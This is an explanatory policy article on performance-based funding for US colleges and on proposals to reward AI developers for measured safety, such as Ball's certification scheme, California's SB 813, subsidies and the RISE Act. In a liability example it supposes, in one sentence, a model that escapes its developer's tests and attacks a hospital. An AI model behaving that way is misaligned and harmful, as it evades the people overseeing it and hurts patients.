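# Rewarding AI Developers for Measured Safety: Lessons from Outcome-Based Public Funding

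## How public money is tied to results, and what is proposed for AI

Outcome-based funding is public money whose amount depends on measured results. Governments have paid colleges, job-training agencies and hospitals this way. One of the longest records comes from public colleges in the United States, where the practice is called performance funding. Lawmakers and researchers now propose similar rewards, such as government contracts, protection from lawsuits, or subsidies, for artificial intelligence companies whose systems do well on safety tests or earn a safety certificate.

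Any such scheme has four parts. A funder, such as a state government, wants something done, and a recipient, such as a public college, does it. A measure stands in for what the funder wants. A state can't directly count "a better educated population," for example, so it counts diplomas. A payment rule then sets how much money the recipient gets based on that measure.

American states traditionally paid colleges mainly for enrolment. In *Lessons Learned*, a review for the think tank Third Way, Li (2018) describes the complaint that colleges received money for each student enrolled and lost nothing if that student failed the course or dropped out. Only 59% of students who set out to earn a bachelor's degree had one six years later. Performance funding pays some of the money when students finish or reach milestones along the way, rather than when they enrol.

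### A worked formula

Suppose a state puts $10 million a year into a fund for two community colleges, Northside and Southside, and splits it in proportion to the points each college earns. An associate degree, which takes about two years of full-time study, earns 1 point. A short certificate, which takes less than a year, earns half a point. Each college awards 400 degrees and 200 certificates, so each earns 400 + (200 × 0.5) = 500 points and receives $5 million.

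The next year Northside awards 400 extra certificates and changes nothing else. It now has 400 + (600 × 0.5) = 700 points out of a total of 1,200, or 58.3%, and receives $5.83 million. Southside's funding drops to $4.17 million, although its results are the same as the year before.

Now suppose Northside found some of those certificate students by steering people away from degrees, so that its degrees fell from 400 to 300. It has 300 + 300 = 600 points out of 1,100 and receives $5.45 million. That is $455,000 more than it started with, for awarding a quarter fewer degrees. Whether the switch pays depends on how many points a certificate earns:

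| Points per certificate | Northside before | Northside after the switch | Southside after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00m | $6.00m | $4.00m |
| 0.5 | $5.00m | $5.45m | $4.55m |
| 0.25 | $5.00m | $5.00m | $5.00m |
| 0.1 | $5.00m | $4.62m | $5.38m |

The top row is realistic. According to Li, policymakers typically began by paying colleges the same amount for every credential, and revised the weights only after certificates became a concern.

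Real formulas have more steps, two of which the Tennessee Comptroller describes. Because many more students pass 12 credits than finish a degree, the state scales each count so that the larger ones don't dominate the total. It also weights each result by the college's mission. Doctoral degrees carry 12.5% of the weight at the University of Tennessee's Knoxville campus and none at its Martin campus, which awards no doctorates. Many states add an equity premium, an extra payment for results achieved with disadvantaged students. Tennessee's was 80% in fiscal 2020, according to *The Landscape of Performance-Based Funding in 2020* (Rosinger, Ortagus and colleagues, 2020). At that rate, a low-income student's degree would earn Northside 1.8 points.

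How much this matters to a college depends on the stake, which is the share of its state money tied to the measured result. If the state gives Northside $50 million and $5 million of that depends on points, the stake is 10%, and the $455,000 gain is less than 1% of the college's state money. If the $5 million is all the state gives, the stake is 100%, and the same gain is 9% of the college's state money.

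The two colleges in the example also compete, because the fund is fixed. Tennessee's first scheme avoided this by paying each college a bonus based only on its own score. *Performance incentives and public college accountability in the United States* (Bogue and Johnson, 2010) uses an imaginary college with a $20 million budget recommendation. It could add at most 2%, or $400,000, and a score of 55 out of 100 added $220,000. A state can also promise a price for every result and pay whatever the total comes to. Colleges then don't compete for money, but the state could owe a large amount.

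### Gaming, cream-skimming and Goodhart's law

Gaming means raising a measured result without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure. Northside's switch to certificates is gaming if the certificates help students less than the degrees they replaced.

Cream-skimming means improving results by choosing easier students, clients or cases instead of improving the service. A university that raises its minimum entrance score will probably graduate a larger share of its students a few years later, even if its teaching has not changed. The graduation rate does not include the students the university turned away.

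Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. Before a state pays for course passes, an 80% pass rate is a fair sign of how much students learned. Once funding depends on the pass rate, instructors feel some pressure to pass weak students, and the same 80% is weaker evidence of learning. This can happen without any cheating if instructors each grade slightly more leniently.

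### Tennessee and the states that followed

Tennessee was the first state to tie college funding to results. The Tennessee Higher Education Commission began design work in 1974/75 with $500,000, much of it from private foundations, and Bogue and Johnson date the first payments to 1979/80, at 23 public colleges and universities. The five original indicators covered accreditation, tests of graduates' general education and of their major subjects, surveys of students and alumni, and peer review of programmes, but not the number of degrees. In its pilot years the scheme largely paid colleges to start assessing themselves. The maximum bonus rose from 2% to 5.45% in 1987, and the commission's *Quality Assurance Funding* page, which carries a guidebook for 2026 to 2031, still lists 5.45%. In 2010 the state added a second and far larger formula, which governs about 80% of its money for public colleges.

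Few other states were as steady. The best history is *New Evidence on the Evolution and Landscape of Performance Funding* (Rosinger, Ortagus and colleagues, 2021), which draws on more than 2,000 budgets, statutes and agency reports. By its count, five states put money into performance funding in 1997, nine in 2000, seven in 2005 and ten in 2010. After the Great Recession, the number rose to 25 in 2015 and 32 in 2020.

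Dougherty and Natow, in *The Politics of Performance Funding for Higher Education*, counted 36 states that had ever adopted performance funding for colleges. Two-thirds of them had dropped it at some point, though many later readopted it. Missouri, for example, paid colleges based on results from 1994 to 2001 and approved a new system in 2002 without funding it. It funded another from 2014 to 2016, but the governor withheld the money in 2017. In 2026 the legislature ordered the state's higher education department to produce an "objective, formula-driven" model by December 1, according to MDHEWD's *Higher Education Funding Framework*. South Carolina's law went furthest, requiring the state to distribute all college funding based on results by 2000, but the share peaked at 7.6% in 2002 and the state then abandoned the system.

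Counts of states with policies for funding colleges based on student outcomes differ, and the popular figure of 41 is easy to misread. Inside Higher Ed reported that 41 states had adopted such policies as of fiscal 2020, but Rosinger and colleagues count 41 states that had one at any time between 1997 and 2020. Their final count of states actually paying colleges this way in fiscal 2020 was 32, up from 29 in the preliminary count they published in January of that year. Unfunded policies add to the confusion, since in 21% of the years in which a state had a policy for its four-year colleges, it tied no funds to student outcomes.

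This matters because of how researchers test whether the policy works. They usually use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change over the same period in places that did not. Say the graduation rate rises from 40% to 46% in an adopting state, and from 41% to 46% in neighbouring states without the policy. The adopter gained six points and its neighbours five, so the estimated effect is one point, assuming the rates would otherwise have risen equally. A researcher who counts an unfunded state as an adopter will tend to understate the effect of real money. Rosinger and colleagues compared four well-known datasets and found no state with performance funding for which all four gave the same years.

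### How much is at stake

The share of state college funding tied to results ranges from almost none to all of it. The figures usually given for fiscal 2020 are 3% in Arkansas and 100% in Ohio. In the later and fuller dataset, the share is under 2% in Arkansas, while in Ohio it is 100% for two-year colleges and 80% for four-year ones. The share was 70% in Kentucky, 80% in Tennessee and 100% in North Dakota. However, North Dakota's formula counts completed credit hours, which is much closer to paying for enrolment than paying for degrees would be.

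Most states were far below these levels. Half of those with funded systems tied less than 7% of state money to results, and Rosinger and colleagues call the policy "a relatively weak policy lever" in most places. Public institutions on average got only about 26% of their total revenue from state sources in fiscal 2016, so 7% of state money was less than 2% of the average college's income. High-stakes states often limited colleges' losses as well. While Kentucky phased in its formula between 2018 and 2020, no college could lose any money in the first year, more than 1% in the second or more than 2% in the third. A weak effect in the national studies could therefore mean that paying for results does not work, or that hardly any state tried it at full strength. The results from Ohio and Tennessee matter more for that reason.

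State performance-based funding for colleges rose from $6.1 billion in 2020 to $9.5 billion in fiscal 2025, before adjusting for inflation, according to the *Performance-Based Funding Report* from SHEEO, the association of state higher education executives. In 2025 it made up 13.3% of state operating funds for two-year colleges and 9.0% for four-year colleges. The report's table shows 25 states paying colleges this way in 2025, down from 29 the year before, partly because it has no 2025 figures for Arkansas and Indiana. Louisiana and Oklahoma kept their formulas but did not use them because of budget cuts or freezes. *Does Performance-Based Funding Work* (Jongbloed and de Gayardon, 2023) found the practice in 21 of 29 European higher education systems in 2021.

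Texas accounts for nearly three-fifths of the growth in the two-year total. Its legislature overhauled community college funding in 2023, and the share of state money tied to results rose from 15% in 2020 to 78% in 2025. The colleges then produced more results than lawmakers had budgeted for. The EduLedger reports that 42 of the state's 50 community college districts were projected to receive less in fiscal 2027 than in 2026, even as student outcomes improved.

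In July 2026 the state's higher education board responded by cutting the bonuses for low-income students and adult learners. TACC (2026), the colleges' association, shows the extra weight for adults falling from 0.50 to 0.40 and a cap of seven state-funded credentials per student in any five years. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that at the same meeting the state's higher education agency recommended a new outcome-based payment for universities. A funder's promise to pay for results is worth less to recipients who have seen it cut the rate after a good year.

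Other states are moving in the same direction as Texas. Indiana's commission approved a new formula in July 2026 and wants the money restored in the next two-year budget (Klemann, 2026, *Higher education commission looks to revive college performance funding*). Iowa lawmakers revived the idea in January, more than a decade after the legislature rejected it. Colorado has kept its system but renamed it "results-informed funding".

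### Three rewards for AI developers

The proposals for AI have the same four parts. The funder is a government, the recipient is a company that develops AI systems, and the measure is a safety score, meaning any measured result from testing a system for harmful or unwanted behaviour. One example is the percentage of requests for help making a weapon that are refused by a model. The payment rule varies by reward.

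When awarding contracts for AI systems, a government agency would require a minimum safety score or favor higher-scoring bidders. If it set a minimum, a developer just below it would lose the whole sale, and one far above it might gain nothing extra.

Liability relief, also called a safe harbor, protects a developer from some lawsuits if it meets a condition. The condition could be holding a certificate from an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems or developers. The developer could then use the certificate as a defence if its system later hurt someone.

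Subsidies most resemble the college formulas. A government would give grants, tax credits or computing time to developers who reach a given score, and could give more for higher scores.

In each case the government would pay for the score, but the public needs a system that does little harm in use. A developer might respond by making its systems safer, or it might do what Northside did and find the cheapest way to raise its score. Researchers have measured what colleges did when states paid them for results, but applying those findings to AI developers is inference. Colleges and developers differ in ways that could make the problem milder or much worse. The question is whether rewards for measured safety would produce safer AI or mainly better scores, and which rules for measuring and paying would make safer AI more likely.

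## The case for rewarding measured AI safety

Governments mostly control dangerous products by writing rules for the makers and letting injured people sue. People who favour rewards think both will work badly for frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at any given time. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, wants governments to license private bodies that certify AI developers, and to protect certified developers from some lawsuits. California lawmakers took up a similar plan in 2025 and passed it in 2026 after removing the protection from lawsuits.

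### Slow rules and unpredictable courts

Many early proposals for regulating AI applied only to models above some threshold, such as the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers then began releasing "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to further training after the main run. Ball points out that many of the thresholds would have missed these models, even though the models were plainly at the frontier. Developers also change their models almost weekly, so a rule written for a particular model soon applies to a different one. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, likewise argued to California lawmakers that technical requirements should be kept out of statutes because they could be obsolete before they take effect.

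Ball expects a government agency to regulate AI badly, though it could update its rules faster than a legislature. AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, and a single regulator would give them all one place to lobby. They might, for example, get it to require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with their work. Agencies also tend to adopt new technology late, and legislatures underfund them. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. Both parties support the controls, but Congress has not given the bureau enough money to enforce them properly.

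He is equally doubtful about lawsuits. Someone harmed by an AI system can already sue the developer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Judges and juries would decide what reasonable care means for AI one case at a time, in whatever order the cases arrived. Most suits end in dismissal or settlement, so they set no precedent for other developers. Awards for similar injuries vary widely. Only about half the money reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries, which works without ordinary lawsuits.

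Lawyers also have a reason to sue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic and sold mainly to Westerners. If Manus hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm.

His more basic objection is about misuse. A fraudster's victims can't sue the phone company, and nobody sues a power company because a customer misused electricity. Ball thinks AI will become a similar technology, with so many uses that no developer could pay for all the harm its customers do. But regulation weakens this comparison. As he acknowledges, many of these industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. Phone and power companies have to follow their regulators' rules, whereas AI developers could choose whether to join Ball's scheme.

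Advocates also argue that a reward for results lets each developer find the cheapest way to meet a safety target. Suppose a state wants models to refuse 99% of requests for help writing malware. A developer could remove malware from its training data for $8 million, train the model to refuse for $3 million, or screen requests with a second model for $2 million. A law that requires the first method would cost the developer $8 million. A reward for reaching 99% would let it choose the $2 million method and switch later if a better one appears.

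This works only if a model that scores 99% on the test also scores roughly 99% in use. If the developer can get the same score for $200,000 by training the model on questions like those in the test, that is the cheapest method, and the public gets very little for its reward. Northside College did much the same when it replaced degrees with certificates.

### Ball's exchange: a certificate for legal protection

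Ball's scheme works as follows:

1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private certifiers that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each certifier publishes standards for safety and security. A developer that wants a certificate picks a certifier and agrees to meet its standards.
3. The certifier audits the developer once a year and can withdraw the certificate.
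4. While the certificate lasts, nobody can win damages from the developer in tort, the branch of law that covers wrongful injury, for harm that someone else caused by misusing its models.
5. The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. The commission periodically audits the certifiers too, and can take away the licence of one that was negligent, for instance by ignoring a developer's violations.

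Say a criminal uses a certified model to break into a hospital's computers, and patients are hurt. The patients sue the developer, arguing that it should have noticed the attack. The developer wins if it was merely careless, but the lawsuit can proceed if it lied to its certifier about how it monitors for attacks. The lawsuit can also proceed if the model escaped from the developer's own tests and attacked the hospital without anyone misusing it. Claims under other laws, such as civil rights and consumer protection statutes, are unaffected.

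A certificate frees the developer from liability for ordinary carelessness about misuse. This protection is very valuable to a company that can't predict what a jury will do, so Ball's complaint about the courts is central to his plan. If courts were quick and consistent, a careful developer would have less reason to want a certificate.

The idea of competing private regulators comes largely from *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version every company must choose a regulator. Ball would make joining optional, so certification also competes with the existing system of lawsuits. He describes this as a kind of market test, but it would show only which system suits developers. A company would join if the protection was worth more to it than the cost of certification, whether or not the public ended up safer.

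Competition between certifiers is supposed to keep costs down and encourage new methods, including automated tests and monitoring by AI. It could also start a race to the bottom, with developers choosing the most lenient certifier. Ball's main safeguard is collective punishment. When the commission revokes a certifier's licence, every developer with that certifier loses its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. A disaster caused by one developer under a lax certifier would therefore expose the others too, which gives them all a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

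How strong this reason is depends on how likely developers think the commission is to act. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a company $20 million a year, and the legal protection is worth $200 million a year. The lenient certifier is a good deal if it raises the chance of losing the protection by less than 10 percentage points a year. Ball calls the penalty blunt and wants it used only for serious misconduct. A commission might also hesitate more to revoke a certifier's licence if many developers share that certifier, because doing so would be more disruptive. If half the industry joined the same lenient certifier, each company could reasonably think its protection was safer than if it had joined alone.

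The plan has other safeguards, such as limits on certifiers' ties to the industry. The commission could license, investigate and delicense, but it would have no broad authority to write rules. Ball wants to stop it from taking on other subjects or giving in to political pressure. If lawmakers wanted certifiers to check for algorithmic bias, for example, he thinks they should offer matching protection from civil rights suits.

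Ball also offers weaker versions for lawmakers who find full protection too generous. They could limit it to incidents below some size, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that size, developers could have either no protection or a rebuttable presumption, meaning the court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the evidence shows otherwise. Alternatively, lawmakers could replace full protection with this presumption for every tort claim. Ball concedes that some developers might then not bother to join.

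In all these versions, a developer earns its reward by meeting a standard of care, whether or not it causes less harm. Ball suggests that lawmakers could later judge certifiers by results, such as the number of injuries involving models from the developers they cover. This is the closest his plan comes to paying for outcomes, but it couldn't begin until there were enough incidents to count.

### How California's SB 813 lost its reward

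California's Senate Bill 813 proposed a version of this idea. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill began in February 2025 as a proposal about how long occupational therapists should keep patient records. On 26 March its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text with a plan for certifying AI. The sponsor was Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow.

The new text made certification an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant win even if everything the victim alleges is true. The law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification shield". A company sued over an injury or property damage could defeat the claim by showing that a state-approved body had certified the AI model or application at the time, unless the company had committed intentional misconduct.

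SB 813 in this form would have given developers much broader protection than Ball's proposal would. Ball would protect them only against claims over misuse by others, and only if they had not been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The bill would also have covered other kinds of claims and protected grossly negligent companies.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for the Senate hearing of 29 April, raises these objections and describes the defence as "near total immunity". In its hypothetical example, a company puts certified driving software into its cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from either the car company or the software developer. The certifier might lose its designation, but that would not compensate anyone.

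The staff also thought the defence would make people less careful. Once a developer had its certificate, it would have little financial reason to look for new dangers or do more than the certifier required. A company using the software would be better off not investigating it, because anything it learned could be used as evidence of intent. Certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards, which is the race to the bottom that Ball tried to prevent. Under SB 813 the attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation, but the staff saw few other checks and doubted that the office could monitor certifiers.

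Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, argued that the defence was unnecessary if certifiers' standards were sound, because a developer could already tell the court that it had followed them. The group also argued that victims should not lose their cases because of poor standards.

More surprisingly, business groups also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague and that the bill excluded industry from the certifying bodies. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted the state to rely on established standards organisations. Neither group thought the offer of legal protection outweighed these concerns.

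McNerney agreed at that hearing to drop the affirmative defence in response to the committee's concerns, and the committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0. The amended text of 1 May replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the court would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, but admissible evidence to the contrary could overcome the presumption. In the driving example, the pedestrian's family could now bring evidence that the developer had ignored known faults. The car company would get no presumption, since the new wording covered only developers.

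The Appropriations Committee's staff warned that the presumption could bring more lawsuits and make them more complicated, with each eight-hour day in court costing about $10,500. On 23 May 2025 the committee held the bill back, and it went no further that year.

On 5 January 2026, McNerney removed the presumption and rewrote the bill around a new state commission that would designate independent verification organizations. The staff analysis for the Senate floor vote, the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), lists no protection from lawsuits and gives no reason for the change. One possible reason is cost, since the expected court expenses came from the presumption. The analysis is confusing on this point because its section on costs repeats the old warning about a presumption the bill no longer contained, and the same paragraph was still there in August.

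TechNet now objected that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". It had also opposed the version with a reward, so its objection is weak evidence of what developers would have accepted. But the objection does support Ball's view that a voluntary scheme needs to offer something. The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7 on 27 January.

SB 813 gained a much weaker legal provision in July. McNerney accepted it as one of several changes responding to feedback from interested groups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The provision would make an audit under the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

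In late August lawmakers removed the commission from the bill, along with its job of writing minimum and advanced safety standards. They also made explicit that no company has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 67 votes to 6, the Senate agreed by 37 to 0, and the governor signed it on 9 September 2026.

| Version | What a certificate or audit does for a defendant in court |
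|---|---|
| Ball's plan, 2025 | Defeats claims over misuse by others, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Defeats claims of injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| SB 813, May 2025 | The court presumes the developer took reasonable care until evidence shows otherwise |
| SB 813, January 2026 | Nothing stated |
| SB 813 as signed, September 2026 | The audit is relevant but does not decide the case |

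Under the final wording, a developer can tell the jury about its audit, and the jury can give it whatever weight it likes. Consumer Attorneys of California had said courts could already do something close to this. The clause, as signed and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), refers only to "the fact that an audit has been performed" and attaches no benefit to a good result. If an audit found serious problems and the developer ignored them, the victim's lawyer, rather than the developer, might want the jury to hear about it.

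The clause could still pressure developers to get audits. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued in a letter to McNerney that companies might feel compelled to get them as protection against future lawsuits, although the law calls them voluntary. It asked lawmakers to add that the lack of an audit can't by itself establish negligence, but they didn't. It also complained that nobody would know which standards counted, since the bill refers to "identified" standards without saying who identifies them or how. If the alliance is right, the law will motivate developers mainly through the risk of looking careless without an audit, rather than through a reward for having one.

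The main incentive supporters could still point to was reputation. Fathom argued that verified companies would gain an advantage over competitors and start a "race to the top". Anthropic supported the final bill because outside experts would check developers' work, and asked for further laws to require safeguards. The state agency in charge has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for verifiers, so the law has no track record yet.

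Similar bodies appear in an Ohio bill and in a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. Two members of Congress released the federal draft in June 2026, and it would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. A compulsory scheme like this does not need a reward to attract developers.

### The economic argument for subsidies

Legal protection is one way to reward safety, and a subsidy is another. The economic argument for a subsidy starts from the fact that some of the benefit of a safer model goes to companies other than the one that made it safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes this problem in a market where one company, the provider, supplies an AI model to several competing businesses.

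One of Tsoy's examples is a group of travel agencies that use the same model to run their customer-service chatbots. The model saves them money, but a chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would hurt the agency's reputation. The model's provider first decides how much to invest in safety. Each agency then negotiates a fee for using the model, and after that decides how much to spend on further safety training for its own chatbot. Finally, the agencies compete for customers.

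Safety investment in this model means collecting examples to train on. An agency's cost per sale is

c = a + b / N^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained chatbot, b sets how expensive accidents are, N is the effective amount of safety training data, and β sets how quickly more data helps. If β is one half, four times as much data halves the cost of accidents. The agency's own examples count in full because they fit its business. The provider's examples count for less, but every agency benefits from them. Tsoy writes this as N = k + (n + 1)^ρ, where k is the number of examples from the agency and n the number from the provider. If ρ is one half, about 10,000 examples from the provider do as much for an agency as 100 of its own.

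Competition gives the agencies a strong reason to invest. For example, two rivals might sell somewhat similar products in a market of 100 million customers, with a top price of $1 and a flat fee for the AI model. If each sale costs them 50 cents, Tsoy's formula gives each a profit of $4.0 million before the fee. If one of them then prevents enough accidents to cut its costs to 40 cents per sale, its profit rises to $6.4 million, and its rival's falls to $3.5 million because some customers switch.

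The safer agency gained $2.4 million, but the two together gained only $1.9 million. The safer agency would therefore be willing to spend more on safety than it is worth to the industry. This is why Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. This doesn't mean they invest too much for the public, since customers also benefit from competition.

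The provider, by contrast, earns money from safety only through the fees it negotiates, and the agencies keep part of the gain. Suppose $1 million of extra safety training would save four agencies $400,000 each, or $1.6 million in total. If the provider can collect half of that through higher fees, it gets back only $800,000, so it won't invest, even though the provider and the agencies together would be $600,000 better off.

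A government could change the provider's decision in several ways. These figures continue the same invented example:

| Policy | Provider's gain or loss from investing | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$200,000 | Nobody; the provider does not invest |
| Subsidy of $250,000 for the investment | +$50,000 | Taxpayers |
| Fines that raise each agency's saving from safety to $600,000 | +$200,000 | Agencies, for the accidents that still happen |
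| Compulsory minimum level, checked by audit | −$200,000 | The provider, unless it leaves the market |

The fine works here even though the agencies pay it, because it makes a safer model more valuable to them, so the provider can charge more for it. Tsoy finds similar results when the provider itself is liable for accidents. In Tsoy's analysis, a compulsory minimum also raises investment, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms. But a strict minimum reduces their profits and might slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. A subsidy avoids that risk but requires public money.

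If this is right, a government with money to spend on safety should give it to the companies that build the underlying models rather than to the many businesses that use them, because those businesses already face pressure from competitors.

Two large gaps separate this argument from a case for subsidizing safety scores. Tsoy assumes that more safety training data always means fewer accidents, so a developer in this model can spend too little on safety but can't raise its measured safety without reducing accidents. The case for the subsidy therefore depends on the government being able to pay for real safety work, and a score might not be a good sign of that work.

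The analysis also covers everyday errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and deliberately leaves out catastrophes. An agency whose chatbot gives bad advice soon hears from its customers. Nobody gets such regular feedback about a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, the sort of risk many people most want safety rewards to address.

### Using the government's own contracts

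A government that buys AI systems can reward safe developers without changing anyone's right to sue or setting up a new fund. It can also raise its requirements with each new contract, which is much quicker than amending a law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee suggested in its 2025 analysis of SB 813 that certification might be attractive enough even without legal protection, if government buyers, businesses and consumers trusted it. Ball argues that developers want to sell to banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses, so a certificate with some government authority behind it could matter more to them than the threat of an ordinary fine.

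The January 2026 version of SB 813 moved a little in this direction. Its new commission would have advised state agencies that buy AI and stayed in regular contact with them, but the plan did not require the agencies to prefer verified products. In June McNerney replaced those duties with writing standards for auditors, and in August the commission was removed from the bill.

An earlier California bill was stricter. SB 892, from 2024, would have required the state's technology department to write a purchasing standard for automated decision systems, which are programs that help make or replace human decisions. Agencies could not have bought any such system until the standard was in place. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he expected delays and higher costs for important projects. As the veto suggests, a government that refuses to buy from developers who have not met its standard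 goes without their products, and it may have to pay more or wait if few developers qualify.

The federal government has already attached conditions about AI behaviour to its purchases. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that required agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order covers accuracy and political bias, not dangerous uses, and sets no score that a model must reach. A safety condition could use the same kind of contract terms, but an agency would first have to choose a test and a passing score.

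## The case for rewarding disclosure instead, or offering no reward

Critics doubt that any safety score is good enough to base rewards on. Some would reward developers only for things an outsider can easily check, such as publishing a document or reporting an accident. Others would offer no reward and instead make developers pay for the harm they cause or obey binding rules. Economists worked out much of the reasoning behind these doubts in the early 1990s, while studying how employers should pay their staff.

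### Why a strong reward can backfire

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, will tend to spend more time on what the tests cover and less on encouraging curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can work better than a bonus in such a job, even if the tests accurately measure the skills they cover.

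George Baker argued in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) that when an employer can't measure what it really wants, the right size for a bonus depends on whether the actions that raise the measure also serve the employer's goal. A safety score could therefore closely track safety today and still be a poor basis for payment, because developers might then raise the score in ways that don't improve safety, as Goodhart's law suggests.

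A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer can make its AI system safer, or can game the safety test by training the system on similar questions. Let a be the amount of real safety work and g the amount of gaming. Then

score = a + kg

cost to the developer = (a² + g²) / 2

where k is the number of points that each unit of gaming adds. A unit of real safety work always adds one point. The squares mean that each extra unit of work costs more than the last, because the developer does the easy things first.

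The government pays b for each point. Another unit of safety work earns the developer b and costs it about a, so the developer adds safety work until a = b. Another unit of gaming earns kb and costs about g, so the developer adds gaming until g = kb. If k = 2 and b = 1, the developer does 1 unit of safety work and 2 units of gaming. The score rises by 1 + (2 × 2) = 5, but safety rises by only 1.

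If each unit of safety is worth 1 to the public, the gain to society is the safety minus the cost of the developer's effort, or b − (1 + k²)b²/2. The payment doesn't change this gain, because it only moves money from taxpayers to the developer. The best reward is therefore b = 1/(1 + k²), which is 0.2 when k = 2.

| Reward per point | Safety | Gaming | Score | Developer's cost | Safety minus cost | Taxpayers pay |
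|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 5 |

A reward of 1 would be ideal if nobody could game the score, because safety is worth 1. When the developer can game it, the same reward is worse than none. The developer spends 2.5, including 2 on gaming, and taxpayers pay 5 for safety worth 1.

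A government probably wouldn't know k, and the score could mislead it. Suppose officials think k is 1. They set the reward at 0.5, which would be right in that case, and expect the score to rise by 1. If k is really 2, the score rises by 2.5. The officials would probably be pleased, although society is slightly worse off than if they had paid nothing.

In this model the reward never makes the AI system less safe, because the two kinds of work don't interfere with each other. Holmström and Milgrom worried more about tasks that compete for the same person's time. Suppose the same engineers do both kinds of work, so the cost depends on their total effort and equals (a + g)²/2. Customers already pay the developer 0.5 for each unit of real safety. Without a government reward, the engineers work only on safety, and a is 0.5.

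A reward of 0.4 per point helps. A unit of safety earns 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and a unit of gaming earns 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the engineers stay with safety, and safety (*a*) rises to 0.9. But at a reward of 0.6, safety earns 1.1 and gaming earns 1.2. The engineers switch to gaming, the score rises from 0.9 to 2.4, and safety falls to zero. Real engineers wouldn't all switch at once, but a large reward could draw some of them away from safety work they were already doing.

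### Protection in exchange for openness: the RISE Act

One way around the problem is to reward something that is hard to fake. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, in June 2025. VentureBeat (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill in Congress to combine legal protection for AI developers with a duty to publish information about their models. To earn immunity from civil suits, a developer would have to:

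1. publish a model card, a technical summary of the training data, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses and limitations;
2. publish the model specification, meaning the full system prompt and other instructions that shape the model's behaviour, with a written reason for each trade secret it blacks out;
3. publish the model's known failure modes;
4. update all of this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new flaw.

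A developer that missed the deadline or acted recklessly would lose its protection. The bill also does not protect fraud or knowing misrepresentation, and it covers only professional use, such as a doctor using a model to plan treatment. A member of the public who got dangerous advice from a chatbot at home could still sue.

Professionals would keep their existing duties. Suppose a model gets children's doses wrong in 3% of cases, and the developer discloses this in the model card. If a doctor uses a wrong dose without checking it and a child is hurt, the family could sue the doctor but not the developer. Lummis presented this as a fair exchange, in which developers are open, professionals use their judgment, and neither should suffer for an honest mistake.

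The developer would get the same protection whether the error rate were 1% or 10%, so the law would give it no reason to understate the figure. For the same reason, the law would not directly reward the developer for reducing errors. Any improvement in safety would have to come from people who read the documents. Hospitals might choose a model with fewer errors, for example, or doctors might check a model's doses more carefully.

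Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, said that his organisation, the AI Futures Project, had advised Lummis's office and tentatively endorsed the bill. He had three reservations, according to VentureBeat. A company willing to accept liability can keep its specification secret, so the bill might reveal least about the riskiest systems. Thirty days could be too long in a crisis. Companies might also redact too much as trade secrets, and he wanted them to explain why each redaction served the public interest.

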